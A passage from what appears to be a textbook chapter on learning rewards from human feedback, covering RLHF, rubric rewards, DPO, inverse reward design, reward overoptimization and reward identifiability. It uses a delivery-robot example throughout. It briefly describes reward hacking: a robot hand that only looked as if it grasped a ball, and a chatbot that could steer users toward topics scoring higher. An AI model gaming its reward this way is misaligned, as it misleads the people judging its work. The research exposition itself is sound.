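Researchers were training agents from comparisons by 2012, but on small problems with hand-picked features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea work with neural networks. The methods now used on language models developed from theirs.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to maximise the reward that the current reward model predicts. The system shows a person pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. For each pair, the person picks one clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the answers so far. It scores a clip by adding up its rewards for the individual steps, so it learns to score single steps even though people only judge clips.

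On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that never saw the true reward did nearly as well after 700 comparisons as agents trained on that reward. Human comparisons were half to fully as efficient as those from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, except on one task where the human ones worked better. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one that the same algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

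The method was meant for tasks with no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the choice model too. Under Bradley–Terry, a person almost never gets an easy comparison wrong. Real people get distracted, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. With this assumption, the same percentages for the delivery robot's owner give penalties of about 1.1 per minute and 5.9 per flowerbed. The ratio between the penalties barely changes in this example, but the inferred reward does depend on what we assume about her mistakes.

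The timing of the comparisons mattered more. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys.

### Chatbots, AI judges and written criteria

For language models, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the usual recipe has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers. They then sample pairs of answers, ask people which is better and fit a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

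$$E\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, with zero meaning the two are identical. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old model gave one time in a thousand, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. The weight $\kappa$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that people used to train the reward model.

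Developers also have a language model, rather than a person, compare the answers using a written description of the trait they want, such as harmlessness. People then write a page of text instead of making thousands of judgements.

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers went further and turned the written criteria into the reward directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic form, in which a list of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for a prompt produces the reward

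$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the score an answer gets on one criterion and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. For a question about mixing two medicines, the list might give 3 points for warning of an interaction, 2 for suggesting a pharmacist and 1 for plain language. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that this kind of training clearly beat training on ratings along a fixed scale, and did at least as well as scoring answers against a model answer.

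Training a model against yes-or-no criteria can improve some qualities more than others. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts, each with about seven such criteria on average, using a language model as the judge. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while answers became a third shorter. Style, phrasing and format improved most, and some factual criteria were still not met. The figure of 30 is probably slightly too high, because it comes from whichever of ten checkpoints did best on those same 81 prompts. A check with a different judge also showed an improvement but was inconclusive.

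Adding up points also loses information. In the medicine example, an answer that only gives the warning earns 3 points, as does one that omits the warning but meets the other two criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the criteria like exam questions that all test one underlying quality, and gives more weight to those that best separate the answers the model is currently producing. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, this method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training algorithm across four benchmarks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science.

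### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They start from the objective above. For any reward $r$, define the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

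$$E_\pi[r] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \kappa \log Z(x) - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of its definition recovers the reward from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x)$$

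Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the new policy's probability of an answer divided by the old model's, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -E\left[\log \sigma\big(\kappa \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \kappa \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\right]$$

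This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), still learns a reward, but the reward is implicit in the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the original model assign to an answer. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely. Computing the reward requires both models.

Suppose a robot at first takes its three routes equally often, and DPO trains it on the owner's comparisons with $\kappa = 1$. After training, it takes C on 70.5 percent of trips, B on 26 percent and A on 3.5 percent. The implicit reward of C is $\log(0.705/0.333)$, or 0.75, and those of B and A are −0.25 and −2.25. These are the true returns of −4, −5 and −7 plus 4.75, a constant shift that comparisons cannot determine anyway.

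In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the older method at summarising and at answering single questions, and it was much simpler to run. Like the older method, DPO assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the reward it learns is only as good as the comparisons.

### Corrections, the off switch and other choices

Besides comparing recordings, the owner nudges the robot aside, scolds it and sometimes turns it off. Jeon and colleagues also treat these signals as choices from a set of options. To apply the Boltzmann rule, the robot needs to know what behaviour each option stands for, since a reward function can score a path but not a push or a sentence. Jeon and colleagues call the mapping from options to behaviour the grounding function, $\psi$, and the rule then scores each option $c$ by $r(\psi(c))$ instead of $r(c)$.

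For a demonstration, $\psi$ changes nothing, since the option is already a path. Other signals need more interpretation:

| What the owner does | Options she had | What the robot takes them to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the robot aside | Every push she could have given | Its planned path, smoothly bent by that push |
| Switches it off | Off, or leaving it alone | Standing still from then on, or finishing its path |
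| Praises or scolds it | Praise or scolding | What it did, or what she had expected instead |
| Says "keep off the grass" | Other instructions she might have given | Any path that fits the words |
| Has left the lawn untrodden | Other states the garden could be in | Any past behaviour that would lead to that state |
| Writes a reward function | Other functions she might have written | How the robot would behave under each in testing |

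Suppose the robot is one minute along route A, with a flowerbed just ahead, and thinks it equally likely that trampling the flowerbed would lower the return by 5 or by nothing. The owner switches it off. Finishing would take one more minute and trample the flowerbed, for a return of −6 if she cares about flowers and −1 if she doesn't. Standing still for that minute gives −1 either way. At temperature 1, she would switch the robot off 99 percent of the time if she cares and 50 percent of the time if she doesn't, so the robot should now be 67 percent sure that she does. If stopping also meant losing a parcel worth 3, the robot could be 95 percent sure, because she would rarely give up the parcel if she didn't care about the flowers. Feedback can therefore be stronger evidence about the reward when the person has to give something up to provide it.

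Using one formula for all these signals makes them easy to combine. If the signals are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, each with its own $\beta$. It can also work out which kind of feedback it would learn most from. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, it learned most from demonstrations early on, when it knew little, and from comparisons later, for fine-tuning. The owner's choice of signal is evidence too. If she could have nudged the robot aside but reached for the off switch, a nudge probably wouldn't have been enough. But all this relies on the robot knowing which options the person had and what each one means. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

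### When the written reward is only evidence

The table's last row has a literature of its own. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals that the robot collects in the test environment when it follows $\tilde w$. Then

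$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

Suppose the delivery robot's engineer tested it on the street with routes A, B and C, and was deciding whether to write a flowerbed penalty of 5 or none. Writing the penalty sends the robot along C, and leaving it out sends the robot along A. If the true penalty is 5, the true return is −4 for C and −7 for A, so at temperature 1 she would write the penalty 95 percent of the time. If the true penalty is 0, the return is still −4 for C but −2 for A, and she would write the penalty only 12 percent of the time. A robot that starts with even odds on these two possibilities and reads a penalty of 5 should be 89 percent sure that the true penalty is 5.

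The test street had no ponds, so the robot would have behaved the same there whatever the engineer wrote about them. The absence of a pond penalty is therefore no evidence of how the engineer values ponds. Suppose the robot later encounters a one-minute shortcut through a pond. Under the written reward the shortcut returns −1, against −4 for route C, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives into the pond. If the robot instead considers it equally likely that a pond is worth −50, 0 or +50, the average is still 0, and maximising expected return would also send it into the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst reward it still considers possible. The shortcut is then worth −51, so the robot takes route C.

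They tested this in Lavaland, a grid of grass, dirt and targets where lava appeared only after deployment. Robots that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious ones largely avoided it. This held even when the robots had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per square, though avoiding lava was much harder when an unreliable classifier sorted the terrain first. The designers in these tests were simulated, and the rewards were simple weighted sums. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. A list of written criteria for a chatbot is also a hand-written reward, so it may be similarly unreliable on prompts its writers didn't foresee.

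### How good must a learned reward be?

A reward model can predict people's judgements almost perfectly and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the robot's street has a fourth route, through a greenhouse, with a true return of −100. A reward model scores A, B and C exactly right but gives the greenhouse route a return of 0. If that route appears in one of every 10,000 recorded trips, the model's average error is 0.01. A robot that maximises the learned reward takes the greenhouse route every time, and its regret is 96.

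More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error on the data, and let $p$ be the lowest probability that the data give to any option. The errors on the best option and on the option the robot picks can add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

With the greenhouse in the data, this allows a regret of up to 100, close to the actual 96. So a small enough error guarantees low regret, but how small depends on the rarest option. For any fixed error above zero, some data distribution makes an option so rare that the learned reward can stay within that error and still lead to high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved general versions of both statements for Markov decision processes in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). Language models are an extreme case, since almost every possible answer is far rarer than one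 in 10,000.

They also showed that penalising distance from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the reference policy takes A, B and C as often as the owner does at temperature 1, and the greenhouse once in 10,000 trips. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives:

| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Trips through greenhouse | Average learned reward | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | −4.36 | −4.37 |
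| 2 | 0.08% | −4.20 | −4.29 |
| 1 | 0.7% | −4.10 | −4.77 |
| 0.5 | 29% | −2.89 | −31.6 |

The learned reward improves in every row. The true return improves slightly at first and then collapses.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

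With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance.

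Random error alone can't explain the fall in true reward. If a learned score is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the score comes from noise, but the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn to score length highly, and training then makes answers longer even after length stops improving them.

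DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula used for reinforcement learning fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

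### Stopping, asking again and planning for the worst

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing before the gold score peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

How far is it safe to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, bell-curved true reward with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

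$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ comes from a selection problem. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average, which is about the most that choosing among them can gain. The formula suggests a KL budget of around $\log(pM)$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at one in a thousand, this is 5.7, roughly the KL divergence from choosing the best of 800 answers. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns, because doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power.

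Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57 percent for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the test is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

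Asking for new comparisons addresses the cause more directly. Once the robot starts using the greenhouse, the owner will soon see a recording of this and reject it. This is why Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training, and why their Pong agent went wrong when they stopped. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, should add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score if $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, but they did not test this prediction.

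If collecting new comparisons is too slow or expensive, training can penalise uncertainty, much as the Lavaland robot did. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the common approach of training several reward models and combining their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If three models give the greenhouse 0, −30 and −120 and all give route C −4, averaging or taking the lowest score would keep the robot on C.

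Such pessimism has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao, who showed in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the idea to DPO by using the lowest implicit reward across several models.

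The models may all make the same mistake. If the three had given the greenhouse 0, −1 and −2, the robot would have driven through it even using the lowest score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that different random seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors. It cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their mistakes. The researchers attribute this partly to fine-tuning all the models from the same language model.

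The experiments with gold models also leave out errors by the people giving the feedback. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model trained on more comparisons of the same kind would still have rewarded this trick, and so would a committee of such models.

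## Which reward functions the data cannot tell apart

If the delivery robot's owner never errs and always takes route C, watching her for another year won't show whether a flowerbed is worth five minutes to her or fifty. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if that data would rule out some candidates but always leave more than one.

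Too little data can look much the same, and so can a misspecified choice model. A hundred comparisons gave only a rough estimate of the penalty for a minute, but a few thousand more would sharpen it. The choice model is misspecified if, for example, the gate on route A is locked and the robot doesn't know it. Every further walk along C then makes the robot surer of a false conclusion about flowers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse misspecification separately, because partial identifiability remains even if the choice model is exactly right and the data never run out. Even more rewards fit the data if nobody knows how the person errs.

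### Groups of rewards

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function $f$. It takes a reward function and returns the data which that reward would produce in the long run. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and a learner can find the right group but not the right member. A use of the reward, such as computing the best policy, is also a function, $g$, and it groups together all the rewards that give the same result. The data are enough for the use exactly when

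$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \qquad \text{for all } R_1, R_2$$

In other words, every group of the data source has to fit inside a single group of the use.

If each minute carries a penalty of 1, an owner who never errs prefers C to A whenever the flowerbed penalty is above 2, so her walks are the same for every penalty above 2. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot will only ever choose among A, B and C, because all these penalties lead to the same choice. But suppose a shortcut on a longer trip would save four minutes and cross one flowerbed. The robot should take it if the flowerbed penalty is between 2 and 4 but not if it is higher, and the owner's walks along C don't show which is true.

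No algorithm can remove this ambiguity. If the data depend on the reward only through some intermediate quantity, they leave the reward at least as ambiguous as that quantity does. In the usual models of a demonstrator, the policy depends on the reward only through $Q$, the expected return of each action, so demonstrations can't distinguish two rewards that have the same $Q$.

### Changes that leave the data the same

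The simplest change is scaling. Doubling both of the owner's penalties leaves the ranking of all policies the same. As before, we can infer the scale from her mistakes only if we know the temperature. At temperature 1, doubling the penalties would make her take C on 88 percent of trips instead of 70.5 percent.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. If a task never ends, every policy collects the same extra amount and their ranking stays the same. But the robot's trips end, so longer trips collect more. Adding 2 per minute changes the returns of A, B and C from −7, −5 and −4 to −3, +5 and +4, and the robot now prefers B to C because B takes longest.

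Potential shaping moves reward around in time. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. It assigns any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a courtyard on the robot's route has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Entering the courtyard adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If the robot stays longer, each extra step changes the reward by $9 - 10 = -1$. If it stays forever, the discounted penalties total $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, which also cancels the bonus for entering.

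The same thing happens on any path. Each potential is added once and subtracted once, except the starting state's, which is only subtracted, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot does. A learned reward function can therefore contain a large bonus for entering a courtyard that doesn't reflect any preference of the owner's, so its individual numbers can't safely be read as preferences.

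Redistribution changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. Suppose a path is equally likely to lead to the left or right side of a fountain. Rewards of +100 for the left and −100 for the right average 0, as do rewards of 0 for both. The owner can choose only whether to take the path, not where it leads, so her choices are the same in both cases. If the odds later become 90 to 10 in favour of the left, the first pair of rewards averages $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 100 = 80$, while the second still averages 0.

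When the data show only optimal behaviour, much larger changes to the reward function can go undetected. The data cannot reveal a change that leaves the same actions best in every state, so the return of a rejected route could be −7 or −7,000. No data constrain the reward for a step that cannot happen, such as entering a pond on the engineer's test street, which has no ponds.

### What each kind of data determines

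Skalse and colleagues determined, either exactly or within bounds, which of these changes each source cannot rule out. In the table, "noisy" means the person follows the Boltzmann choice rule at a known temperature, and a path is a sequence of states and actions.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that takes every tied action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
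| A Boltzmann or maximum entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of partial paths of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of partial paths | Scaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, other changes that keep the order of single-step rewards | Not always |
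| Choices between lotteries over whole paths | Scaling, plus everything that noisy comparisons of whole paths leave open | Yes |

So most of the ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. In the first row, though, optimal behaviour identifies the best policy but, as Skalse and Abate show, generally doesn't determine how the other policies rank. That matters because learning algorithms often produce a policy that is good but not optimal. Data from a Boltzmann demonstrator determine the whole ranking.

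The phrase "every tied action" matters too, because if an owner who never errs has two equally good routes and always takes the same one, the robot can't tell whether the other route is just as good or much worse.

Comparisons rule out redistribution because a person who watches a recording sees which side of the fountain the robot reached. Comparisons of partial paths determine almost everything about the reward function, but only because they include unusual pairs, such as a single step against no step. How often the person prefers the step to nothing gives that step's reward directly. Real comparisons rarely include such pairs. If both clips in every pair have the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward raises both scores equally, so the data can't determine whether the robot should hurry or dawdle.

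Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not. For example, knowing $Q$ for every action would rule out potential shaping but not redistribution. Adding the return of every whole path would rule out redistribution too, though those returns alone would not rule out all potential shaping. Within a single environment, however, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities.

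### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward function than noiseless ones. An owner who never errs picks C over B and B over A every time, and however often she repeats these choices, they show only that a flowerbed matters more to her than three minutes. An owner who sometimes errs makes more mistakes when two options are close, so her error rate shows how close they are. The earlier figures of 73 and 88 percent therefore give a penalty of exactly 5.

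The size of the differences in return matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a new path leads to route A or route C with equal probability. With a flowerbed penalty of 5, its average return is −5.5, which is worse than route B's −5. With a penalty of 3.5, its average return is −4.75, which is better. Both penalties fit the noiseless comparisons, so those comparisons cannot determine even which policy is best.

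Asking about gambles gets the same information without any mistakes. Suppose the owner is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability 2/3 and A otherwise. If $f$ is the flowerbed penalty, then

$$-5 = \tfrac{2}{3}(-4) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2 - f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 5$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that consistent choices among gambles determine a utility function up to its scale and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this result to whole paths and work out what it implies for reward functions, which gives the last row of the table.

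What we can learn from the owner's mistakes depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose she instead gets every comparison wrong 10 percent of the time, however different the two options are. She then picks C over B and B over A 90 percent of the time each, and any flowerbed penalty above 3 fits. If her errors follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one, 73 and 88 percent imply a flowerbed penalty of 4.9 minutes instead of 5.0. But if she picked B over A 99.9 percent of the time, the normal distribution would imply 8.0 minutes and the Gumbel 9.9. Skalse and colleagues warn that many kinds of noise don't reveal the sizes of reward differences in this way. We should therefore trust the order of a learned reward's predictions more than the gaps between them.

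### Scores that can't be compared across prompts

In language models, people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Let $b(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the answer. If we add it to every score, the Bradley–Terry probability becomes

$$\sigma\big([r(x, y_1) + b(x)] - [r(x, y_2) + b(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

so the offset disappears, and no number of comparisons can determine it. The term $\kappa \log Z(x)$, which cancels in direct preference optimisation, is an offset of this kind. The ambiguity is larger when a reward has several components. Drago and colleagues show that, in their model, infinitely many sets of component rewards fit once there are three or more objectives.

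Suppose a reward model assigns scores of 2 and 0 to two answers to a question about a recipe, and 1 and −1 to two answers to a question about a medicine. If we add 10 to both medicine scores, the model still predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer in each pair 88 percent of the time. The best policy under the usual training objective also stays the same, because every policy gains the same 10 on the medicine question and the penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't change.

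The offset matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A service that shows only answers scoring above 5 would now show both medical answers, including the worse one, and neither recipe. Comparing two chatbots' average scores is safe if they answer the same prompts, because the offsets cancel. Otherwise, a chatbot that receives more medical questions could score higher on average without giving better answers.

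Conversations are a harder case because the chatbot's answer affects what the user asks next. If training adds up the scores of all the turns, each medical turn adds an extra 10, and the chatbot can raise its total by steering people towards medicine. An offset that depends only on the prompt is never cancelled later, as a bonus from potential shaping would be.

### When the environment changes

One of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour is to use it somewhere new, and here the ambiguity is much more serious. Let $\tau_1$ be the dynamics of the environment where the robot learns and $\tau_2$ those of the one where it will work. Choose any numbers $L(s,a)$ at all. Skalse and colleagues prove that some redistribution $R_2$ of the true reward, which is indistinguishable from it under $\tau_1$, satisfies

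$$E_{s' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big] = L(s,a) \qquad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \ne \tau_2(s,a)$$

Wherever the dynamics differ, the data do not constrain the average reward that the robot will expect in its new environment. The fountain example shows how the proof works. With even odds, rewards of $+k$ and $-k$ average zero for any $k$. At 90 to 10 they average $0.8k$, which can equal any number, depending on $k$. Even a small change in the odds is enough, since at 51 to 49 the average is $0.02k$, and rewards of ±4,000 still produce an average of 80.

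In a grid example from Skalse and Abate, the action "right" on slippery ground moves the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If each leftward move has the negative of the matching rightward move's reward, and straight moves up and down have 0, the agent goes right under either reward function. On dry ground, where "right" always means straight right, it goes left under the second.

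The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. But potential shaping then becomes a problem, because its bonus is attached to an action instead of a place. Suppose turning left at the gate leads to the courtyard. A learned reward may give 9 for turning left and subtract 10 for leaving the courtyard. If builders change the left turn so that it leads straight to the street, the robot still gains the 9 but never loses the 10. If the reward depended on the next state, the robot would not get the 9, because it would no longer enter the courtyard. Either form of reward therefore leaves one obstacle to transfer.

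Changing the discount causes similar trouble. A courtyard potential of 10 cancels at a discount of 0.9, but at 0.8 it leaves a gain of $9 - 0.8 \times 10 = 1$. A potential of 1,000 leaves a gain of 100, enough to outweigh all the flowerbeds the robot is likely to meet. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any change of discount in an environment where actions affect what happens next, the data are consistent with a reward as far from the true one as their distance measure permits, and this measure puts bounds on the worst possible regret. The same result holds for any change of dynamics, even in a single state.

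These are worst cases, and they are less worrying if we know something about the reward in advance. If the true and learned rewards both lie between −100 and +100, a shift from even odds to 51 to 49 can separate their averages by at most 4 in one step. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would choose 0 and 0 for the fountain over +4,000 and −4,000. Skalse and Abate note that such a preference can make the learned reward accurate with high probability if true rewards tend to be simple too, though the accuracy then comes from the assumption about rewards rather than from the demonstrations.

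Noisy comparisons of partial paths determine the reward of every step that can happen, provided the noise has the assumed form. The learned reward therefore still applies when the same outcomes have different probabilities, but the comparisons don't determine the reward for outcomes that were previously impossible.

### Watching people with different horizons or surroundings

The most direct remedy is to observe the same reward at work in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first work out how much a single setting leaves open. They assume that the reward depends on the state and action, and that the person follows a maximum entropy policy $\pi$ with a known temperature $\lambda$. For any numbers $v(s)$ one cares to choose, exactly one reward produces that policy and gives the states those values:

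$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

Here $T$ holds the dynamics. The policy determines the first term, but $v$ can take any value. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 unknowns, one per state.

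Observing a second person with the same reward but a different discount gives more equations that the reward must satisfy. Suppose the robot has learned the false courtyard reward from someone with a discount of 0.9. For someone with a discount of 0.8, this reward would make the courtyard worth 1 more than it is. At temperature 1, that person's odds of entering it would then be 2.7 times what they actually are, so the robot can detect the mistake from their behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under two discounts, or in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

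*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not sufficiently different if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first, and with another potential in the second, can produce the same false reward. Both people would then behave as though that false reward were true, so identification fails.

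Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. With $n$ states, let $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ be the matrices of dynamics for action $a$ in the two environments. Stack one row of blocks for each action:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix}$$

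The two people's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2n - 1$, meaning that it has $2n - 1$ linearly independent columns. There are $2n$ unknown state values, and the required rank is one less because the behaviour cannot determine the constant.

The test shows that observing two discounts in one environment identifies the reward only if the actions also differ enough in where they lead. If every action had the same consequences, we could learn nothing about the value of the future from anyone's choices, however patient the person. The same test determines whether one person's behaviour is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state.

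A robot cannot learn some rewards, however many people it watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather or a stock index, changes by itself and nothing else affects it. The robot's owner may love sunshine, but this doesn't affect her choices because she can't control the weather. This rarely matters for a delivery robot, but it could matter to someone who wants to know how well off the owner is, or for a machine that can control the weather.

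The test depends on demanding assumptions. Both people must have the same reward, and the learner must know how each of them discounts the future and how noisy their choices are. Rolland and colleagues note that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, so the ordinary test can mislead when the dynamics are only estimates, and they provide a separate condition for that case. For many purposes, the learner doesn't need the true reward. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which another reward that fits both people still leads to the best policy in a third environment.

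### Deadlines and the shape of the environment

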